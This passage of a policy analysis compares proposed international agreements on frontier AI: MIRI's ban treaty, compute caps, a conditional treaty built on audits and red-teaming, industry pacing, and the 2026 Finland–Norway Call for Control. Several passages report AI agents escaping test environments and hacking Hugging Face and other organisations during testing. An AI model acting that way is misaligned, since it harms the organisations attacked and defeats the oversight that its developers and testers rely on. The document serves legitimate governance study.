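Articles V to VII require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in monitored facilities. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach the monitored band and two years to reach the banned one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the aim is to prevent superintelligence while leaving most household and personal computing alone.

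### Who decides, and what happens to violators

All parties belong to a coalition, but Article III gives the main powers to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree before the Council can take any positive decision. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, although that board has many more members. A Coalition Technical Body below the Council proposes changes to the thresholds, the approved techniques and the boundaries of forbidden research. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the Council can amend the treaty without their consent.

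Vetoes can favour either caution or risk. In the monitored band they favour caution, because a single refusal stops a training run. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, so the inspectors will turn down some harmless projects. Supporters of a ban can accept that, since a needless refusal does much less harm than a catastrophe.

Permanently lowering a threshold also requires both governments to agree. If better methods made runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous but the US or Chinese government didn't believe it, an emergency limit would lapse after thirty days, and the more optimistic government would have decided for everyone. The consensus rule, which Scher and colleagues present as a defence against pressure to weaken the limits, makes them just as hard to tighten.

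If one party suspects another of cheating, the accused party must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The procedure is adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. The Council can then impose more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Article XII allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres if it has credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, even if that state never joined the treaty. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges and was reportedly an American and Israeli project, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.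 They wrote the threat into the treaty because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

States have attacked facilities they feared, but these precedents don't show that a treaty can make such attacks lawful, and an agreement among some states cannot take away the rights of states outside it. The Council is supposed to review each attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

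### The restriction of research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because a limit on compute alone would not hold. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model needs C₀ FLOP today, then after t years an equally capable one needs

C = C₀ / 3^t

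A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years, close to the line for the ban. In ten years it would take about 1.7 × 10²¹, which is below the monitored band and which 16 H100s could complete in about 30 hours. The trend may not last that long, but the drafters want a halt that could go on for decades. Progress can also come in jumps. One study they cite credits the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a sevenfold saving, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, or none.

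Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would class each restricted topic as controlled and monitor the work, or class it as prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

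Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The drafters' best precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The microbiologists' pause before Asilomar is a weaker precedent because it was voluntary and lasted less than a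 year. Operation Paperclip, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the war, is also weaker. It shows that governments can control where scientists work, but the United States wanted them to keep building rockets.

In his talk, Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" and says that verifying it is one of the plan's weak points. A few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers would leave little for inspectors or satellites to find. Under the formula above, a long halt depends on the research ban. If the ban fails, the limits on chips and training only delay the outcome.

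### Other versions of the ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) preceded MIRI's draft. It also sets the line at 10²⁴ FLOP but starts regulation at 10²¹, a tenth of MIRI's figure. Andrea Miotti, who now leads the campaign group ControlAI, took parts of the text from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. His treaty is stricter than MIRI's in that it also bans possessing and using models above the line, which would have made GPT-4, already on the market at the time, illegal. MIRI would let people keep running such models.

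Miotti's treaty would not ban research. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the line, and they would expect to lower it as training methods improved. Leaving research alone would spare scientists a good deal of interference, but to keep pace with a threefold improvement each year, the line would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues object that this would eventually require government monitoring of ordinary home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible. Miotti also leaves a lot for later negotiation, including the agency that would enforce the treaty. States would report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but he doesn't define how large.

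The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, international institutions would stop rivalry between states from undoing the ban, and in the third, scientists would work out how to keep very powerful AI under human control. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, has no fixed term and would last until conditions improved, perhaps until alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had succeeded consistently for several years. Miotti's treaty would end the ban when the new agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

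Aguirre's demands are less like a treaty. Scher and colleagues place his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* among the plans to prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it. In his September 2026 statement, Aguirre calls on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also wants licences required before development and again before release, executives held criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and unsafe companies excluded from national markets. The statement contains no compute limit or end date.

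One advantage of his approach is that a country could start by itself. Excluding a company from a large market might change its behaviour without a deal between the United States and China, although it wouldn't stop a government building superintelligence for its own use. A halt to recursive self-improvement would also target the danger more directly than a compute limit, but an inspector would find it much harder to tell when a laboratory had crossed the line.

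### The price of stopping

Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks themselves. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. In his talk, Scher contrasts a ban on AI development with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion on the stock market in August 2025. A market's size and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to make the Montreal Protocol a poor guide to how governments would treat AI.

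The proponents respond to the objection about lost benefits by saying that people would keep what they already have. Companies could keep running existing models, and factories could keep making chips under supervision. The technical body could also permit very large training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The main loss would be general-purpose models not yet built. Nobody knows what those would be worth, but if they would have led to cures, a halt of several decades would result in deaths that those cures could have prevented.

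Scher and colleagues weigh this against a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. That comparison is incomplete, because a ban wouldn't reduce the risk to zero. Secret projects could still succeed, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. If, for illustration, the chance of extinction were 10 per cent without the ban and 6 per cent with it, the ban would reduce the risk by four percentage points rather than ten. Four per cent of the world's population is still more than 300 million people, so the case for a ban could still hold, but it would depend on how well the ban worked as well as on how dangerous superintelligence is.

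Scher and colleagues want an agreement that allows for a long halt, which leaders could cut short if making AI safe turned out to be easier than they feared. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do much of the safety research itself, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, has a team working towards this. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

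Another worry is that tools for tracking chips and researchers would also be useful to a repressive government. The drafters accept this but consider the present course worse, because it might leave between one and ten people controlling a superintelligence with little public oversight. This reply works only if somebody could control a superintelligence, but most of their case for the ban rests on the view that nobody currently could.

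The drafters admit that there is also no political will for such an agreement. Leaders at the United Nations called for stronger controls on AI in September 2026, but according to Aguirre's institute, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. MIRI's researchers outline a staged approach that starts with joint American and Chinese declarations and exchanges of information, with binding limits only later. This is slower than the text of their treaty suggests, and it is in tension with their warning that delay will make the ban harder to enforce.

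### Should one international project be exempt?

Supporters of a ban disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to cross the line. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single consortium be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) The member states would finance the consortium together, keep it highly secure and share the benefits. Miotti and Akash Wasil took up the idea in *Taking control* (2023), where the consortium also enforces the global compute cap.

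The treaty Miotti published a month later has no explicit exemption, although its future agency would research "highly powerful" AI systems. He doesn't explain how the agency, without first building something above the line, could gather convincing evidence that it can build superintelligence safely.

An exempt consortium would offer governments a share in future benefits in return for giving up their own projects, and with no competitors it would have less reason to hurry. It would also address the unilateralist's curse, although a single decision-maker can still be wrong, and its mistake might be irreversible.

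Critics reply that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, nobody at an international laboratory does either. If the line is low enough to cross safely, governments will want to cross it for their own purposes. If crossing it is dangerous, it is still dangerous when the consortium does it. Better security can prevent theft, but it may not contain a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues side mostly with the critics. Their draft exempts particular uses that officials consider safe, but it has no exemption for a project to build superintelligence. They mention a cautious, globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later, so part of the disagreement is about timing. Hausenloy and colleagues would set up the consortium before the problem of control is solved, whereas MIRI wants progress on that problem first.

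An exemption also makes the ban harder to defend to countries that aren't part of the laboratory. If strict security and supervision make one project acceptable, a government can reasonably ask why its own companies shouldn't be allowed to work under the same conditions.

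## The case for allowing development only under international conditions

A government that wants the same conditions as an international laboratory is in effect asking for a different treaty that would let anyone train a frontier model as long as it passes the required checks. Supporters of such a treaty accept much of the argument for a ban, including the danger that humans could lose control of AI, but they would stop a model only if inspectors found it too dangerous.

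Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out a detailed version, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. According to the Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the group first proposed the idea in *Time* magazine a year earlier.

### How the conditional treaty would work

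The treaty would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of compute. Scholefield and colleagues leave that amount to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, which would also decide how to count compute and when to revise the threshold. By early 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or something similar. A developer could exceed the threshold but would then have to accept audits of its model, security and management.

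The audit consists of evaluations, which test what the model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it cause harm. Some of the testers must work for a safety institute or another public body, and they need more access than an ordinary user. With the deepest access, they can examine the model's parameters, watch its internal activity and train it further. This access matters because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be capable of helping, and further training can remove the refusal.

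The security audit checks whether an intruder could steal the model, since anyone who obtained its parameters could remove its safeguards. The governance audit covers the company's risk management procedures and its "safety culture", an idea from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by sending people to read documents and interview staff about how they understand the risks. Accredited private firms could carry out both audits.

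The treaty divides the work as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developers above the threshold | Let public testers examine models during training; undergo security and governance audits |
| Cloud providers | Check who their customers are; report how much compute they use |
| Safety institutes | Set the threshold; approve the timing of tests; judge whether a risk is unacceptable |
| States | Oversee the supply of chips; enforce the rules, including any pause |

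An institute could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a stated level. Scholefield and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below one in ten thousand per year. An AI developer would have to defend a comparable figure with far less evidence.

The treaty would "ideally" cover military as well as civilian models, which would close the largest gap in the Council of Europe's convention. It has no exemption for an international laboratory, so a consortium like MAGIC would face the same audits as a company. Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

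To persuade states to join, they consider joint research, a share in the benefits of AI, and trade, and they find the last two most promising. An earlier proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international body certify states that meet its standards. To stay certified, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Governments could also pressure companies directly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their combined markets only after pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

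### What earlier proposals agree and disagree about

Before designing their treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals for international agreements published since 2023. Most would use a training compute threshold to identify the models that need attention, and the threshold is expected to change as training methods improve. There is also broad support for checking a company's security and procedures as well as its models.

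Proposals differ by a factor of ten thousand on how much training compute should trigger regulation. Miotti and Wasil would start at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. Even the highest of these is only about half the estimated training compute for GPT-4. National rules have tended to start higher. President Biden's executive order, for example, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

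Proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Some apply a single set of requirements. Others reserve larger models for a joint international laboratory, and Bilge would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues use levels of risk instead. They would reserve work above a "tolerable" level for the joint laboratory and halt work above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

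A deeper disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence that a model is safe, ideally by showing how it reaches its conclusions, though they accept that nobody can do this yet. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. He points out that the usual tests are better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. Righetti therefore suggests harder tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

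### One training run under the treaty

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and an American company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. With 100,000 H100 chips at the speed they reach in practice, the run would take nearly five months.

Scholefield and colleagues don't describe a notification procedure, but the company would presumably have to report a planned run so that an institute could schedule tests for it. If the company didn't report the run and rented its chips, the cloud provider's reports should reveal it. If the company owned the chips, the authorities would have to look for signs such as chip purchases and high electricity use.

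The treaty doesn't specify the order of the audits either. Checking security and governance before training would make sense, while there is still nothing to steal. For example, an accredited auditor might find that too many employees would be able to copy the model's parameters. The company would then restrict access, and training would begin once the auditor was satisfied.

The institute has approved monthly tests. Nothing alarming turns up in the first two months. In the third, testers train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, and it gives detailed and apparently correct advice on making a dangerous virus. The company replies, as Righetti might, that good answers don't prove a beginner could make the virus. A randomised trial could test this, but recruiting people and watching them work in a laboratory might well take longer than the rest of the training run.

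The treaty's wording leaves unclear who bears the burden of proof. An institute "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer must show it is safe. But states have to ensure a pause if the institute determines that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institute. Our imaginary testers are worried but unsure, so they can't reach either conclusion. If doubt is enough to stop training, the treaty could be almost as strict as a ban whenever the science of testing is weak. If the institute must prove danger, many risky models will get through.

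Suppose the institute decides the risk is unacceptable. It can't close a data centre itself, so the US government orders the company to stop. The company still has a partly trained model, and the proposal leaves open whether it may use this model internally or continue related research. The company would have good reason to argue, since at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, although it could use them for other work during the pause.

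The treaty has no appeal procedure, so an American company would probably go to court, where it might argue that the order violated its right to free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights (the parameters). They also argue that restrictions on publishing a model would be a prior restraint, which means the government blocks speech before it occurs. American courts rarely allow this. A pause in training might be easier to defend than a ban on publication, because it would prevent the company from producing new weights without restricting its existing ideas.

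A workable treaty would need an appeal process faster than a lawsuit. For example, a second institute could repeat the tests within a fixed time while the pause remained in force. The parties would also need to agree on what the company must do to resume training.

### The calls for pacing and the legal designs of 2026

By September 2026 part of the industry was asking for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes it as a call for the industry to deliberately slow the development of capabilities until safety research can catch up. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Amodei lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among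 the risks, and warns that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make them worse. Anthropic had previously tried to get companies to compete on safety. He now believes that "fully addressing the risks requires even more prudence".

According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), the essay proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

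Pacing would slow every developer, including those whose models have passed every test, whereas the conditional treaty would stop particular models. The two could work together, because evaluators inside a company could do much of the work the treaty requires of public testers. A treaty would also help with a problem that Seul and colleagues raise in their title. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, which is partly meant to stop rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Their legal risk is much lower if a government orders all of them to slow down.

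Four days after Amodei's essay, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that tech leaders' statements about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. This work falls to governments because a company can slow itself down but can't bind its foreign competitors.

In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) claimed in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Such constraints would require companies to report on their work and open it to auditors, and states to impose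 the limits and give one another some means of checking them. This is close to the conditional treaty, except that Martin and Kelly put more weight on the incentives of the two leading powers.

Others would spread the conditions over several agreements and laws. The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes binding national laws in the countries with frontier laboratories and internationally agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release. Inspections like the IAEA's would cover only the most capable systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also starts from national regulation and asks how governments could be sure that nobody was conducting secret or unsafe training runs.

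These designs differ sharply from what Washington has adopted. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six companies endorsed internal monitoring, a team to check it, outside auditors and board oversight. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" each of them "should" adopt these controls, and says that any government lawyer would strike both words from a real security agreement. By this standard, the drafters of a conditional treaty would need to turn Scholefield and colleagues' recommendation that states "should ensure" a pause into an obligation.

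### Who decides that a risk is unacceptable

Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help with an attack, but whether that likelihood is acceptable is a political question. A government hoping for new medicines may tolerate more risk than one that expects little benefit. The parties could answer part of this objection by agreeing on acceptable levels of risk in advance and leaving the institutes to judge whether a model exceeds them. Nuclear regulators work roughly this way. The institutes would still have to rely heavily on judgment, because the estimates for AI are so uncertain.

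It also matters which institute decides. Scholefield and colleagues would give the power to a network but don't say how the network would vote. They cite research suggesting that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results.

This could bring back the unilateralist's curse, because a company could take its project to whichever country had the most optimistic institute. With five independent judges, as in the earlier example, giving every institute a veto would cut the chance of approving a harmful project worth −1 to about one in ten thousand, but a good project worth +1 would have a 58 per cent chance of being blocked. A majority vote would get either project wrong about 3 per cent of the time. So there is a strong argument for some kind of joint decision,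 even if only one institute has full access to the model.

At present the members of such a network would be very unequal. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the main US testing agency has an annual budget of only $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers. China has no central institute for AI safety. Many of its best experts work at private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to companies' most advanced models. Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releases, so the government can intervene, but it would need a body with both the expertise and the power to run the tests.

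### Can the auditors stay independent?

Developers know their own models best and may be better at bringing out the models' abilities, but they lose money if they find a serious danger. A private auditor has a similar but weaker conflict of interest if the developer pays for its work and can choose another firm next time. Scholefield and colleagues would accredit private auditors and use them mainly for security and governance, leaving the most sensitive tests to public bodies.

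But public bodies aren't neutral either. If a government believes that its security depends on leading in AI, its safety institute may face pressure to approve domestic companies' models. The pressure would be worst for military models, because the same government would develop the system, test it and decide whether to act on the result. Few states would let foreign testers examine the internals of a military model.

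International inspectors could reduce the suspicion, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest them for checking compliance. Institutes could also confirm one another's results without seeing all the underlying secrets. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026) treats certifying evaluations as one of three main goals for verification. Without some check of this kind, the treaty would be weakest between the most intense rivals, because other countries would have to trust the home institute.

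Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* raises a more basic objection, that tests before release fall far short of addressing the threat from superintelligence. Even an honest auditor will miss a danger that the tests can't detect. The UK's own institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

The conditional treaty does better than pre-release testing because it requires tests during training, when there is still time to stop. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. A model might become dangerous between tests, and the Hugging Face attack showed that an AI system can escape its limits during a test. The institutes could respond by testing more often and insisting on better containment. If they also refused to approve any model without convincing evidence of safety, the treaty would amount to a ban until someone produced that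 evidence, and supporters who were serious about the condition would have to accept that.

### Would anyone obey a pause?

Some evidence suggests that companies would. In June 2026, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models, the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Persuasion reports that the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, forcing the company to disable Mythos and Fable 5, a scaled-back version. So a government with legal power over a leading AI company can make it withdraw a product quickly. But these measures came from the companies' own government and applied to deployment. An international finding meant to stop a training run would depend on that government's willingness to enforce it.

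That willingness is the harder problem. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's post objected that dominant countries rarely give up an advantage, and compared AI with the struggle to get large polluters to cut carbon emissions. The leading country would probably be the first to train a model that failed the tests. Its rivals could then catch up until their own models failed, which makes the treaty more attractive to China than to the United States. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. A conditional pause wouldn't lock China into second place, so China might need less of this pressure to agree, but American politicians would need more persuading.

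One reply is that stopping may reduce the leader's advantage less than people think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. It concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead, whereas limiting compute or research methods would reduce it. A pause in training is closer to those limits than to a delay in releases. But the estimates assume that China continues without restrictions, so a treaty that bound both countries should reduce the American lead less.

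Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Penalties might help, but there is a limit to how large they can be. The model in *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a participant for whom membership is worth V and compliance costs C. If inspectors sometimes punish honest participants by mistake, with probability p, joining is worthwhile only if the fine F satisfies

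F < (V − C) / p

Suppose that membership is worth €10 billion to a participant, compliance costs €4 billion and the chance of a mistaken fine is 5 per cent. An honest participant then gains from staying in the treaty only if the fine is below €120 billion. If the chance of a mistake is 30 per cent, the limit falls to €20 billion. If cheating would gain a participant €15 billion and inspectors would catch it half the time, the fine must be above €30 billion to deter it. A fine between €30 billion and €120 billion therefore works with the more accurate inspectors, but with the less accurate ones no fine both deters cheating and keeps honest participants in the treaty.

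A physical limit on training would depend less on fines. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes replacing chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run approved ones. This would make a general pause easier to sustain, but it suits the conditional treaty less well because a company whose model passed its tests would still need training chips to continue.

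The US government is unlikely to accept the commitment for now. The Indian Express reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A network of national institutes may be easier to accept, because it is less centralised than a world regulator and the home government would still enforce the pause. But Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding AI regulation, although four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

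## The case for building common standards and an institution first

Governments that want international rules for frontier AI can start work before the United States changes its position. Under a more gradual approach, willing governments would start with common tests, reports of serious incidents and a standing institution to run this work. Binding limits would come later, once enough states trusted the tests to accept obligations based on them.

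One argument for this order is that nobody can enforce a limit without an agreed way to measure what it limits. Under the conditional treaty, for example, two safety institutes using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Common tests would remove some of the disagreement, though they wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

Sharing information should also weaken the unilateralist's curse, even if every state remains free to act alone. In the earlier example of five agents and a project worth −1, information that halved the typical error would cut the chance that at least one goes ahead from 58 to 11 per cent. But with twenty agents, the chance would still be 37 per cent even with that information, and better information won't restrain a government that goes ahead to gain an advantage over its rivals.

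### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The main diplomatic attempt at this approach began on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

The Call binds nobody. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory. Its signatories make three requests:

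- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

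Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison reflects an ambition more than the Call's text, because IAEA inspectors work under binding agreements with the states they inspect, while crossing a threshold under the Call would lead only to a meeting. Suppose the threshold were the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Once a developer or safety institute reported a model that could do this, the institution would bring governments together to compare evidence and decide whether to ask for more tests, a delay or nothing. The meeting could still be useful if it took place before other developers reached the same ability, but somebody would first have to define the threshold and require developers to report crossing it.

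Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The eleven European countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The other nine are Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

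The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the Call's signatories, as The Jakarta Post reported in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). All six had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Without them, very few of the companies that train frontier models fall under the signatories' jurisdiction.

The signatories were reacting partly to AI systems that had escaped their tests and broken into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and models from Anthropic and Meta had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

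CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, sees these incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of a larger danger. If he is right, they are weak evidence for limiting how capable models may become, but still a good reason to report incidents, since engineers can fix a failure only if they know about it.

On the day of the launch, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on loss of control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed both documents and encouraged experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel's advice isn't binding, but a shared scientific account can help negotiations begin.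 The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, two years before governments adopted the framework convention on climate change.

Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, said the Call had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues that governments have lost control of companies rather than of a technology, and that companies will carry on undisturbed during the years it takes to negotiate a global agreement. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

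Spielkamp is probably right that enforcement would be quicker, and governments could do it while they negotiate. But enforcement depends on the same few governments. Finland can't make an American prosecutor charge an American executive, and European law has little power over a model that a company never offers in Europe.

### What the signatories have done since

Nine more countries signed soon after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong : AI incident reporting*. By 2 November about 30 had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). On 28 October Stubb and Støre hosted an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries. Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international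 mechanisms.

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed that interested countries pilot ways of sharing incident reports securely before they build a wider system. His model is aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are much more common, so investigators can find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. If an AI agent got out of one laboratory's test environment, for instance, other laboratories could check whether theirs had the same flaw.

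Such a reporting system would be hard to run for AI. In the United States, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies would want similar protection, but governments may not want to promise it after a serious break-in. Other people could also use a detailed report to repeat the attack.

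Several governments are working on parts of this. Finland and Estonia asked for EU measures to deal with serious AI incidents, and Hungary proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin and will return to it on 5 February 2027. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

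Britain was not among the original signatories but has joined some of the technical work. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 November, Britain and Norway committed to explore closer cooperation between their AI institutes, including shared practices for testing models. Such technical work can bring in governments that dislike the politics of an appeal.

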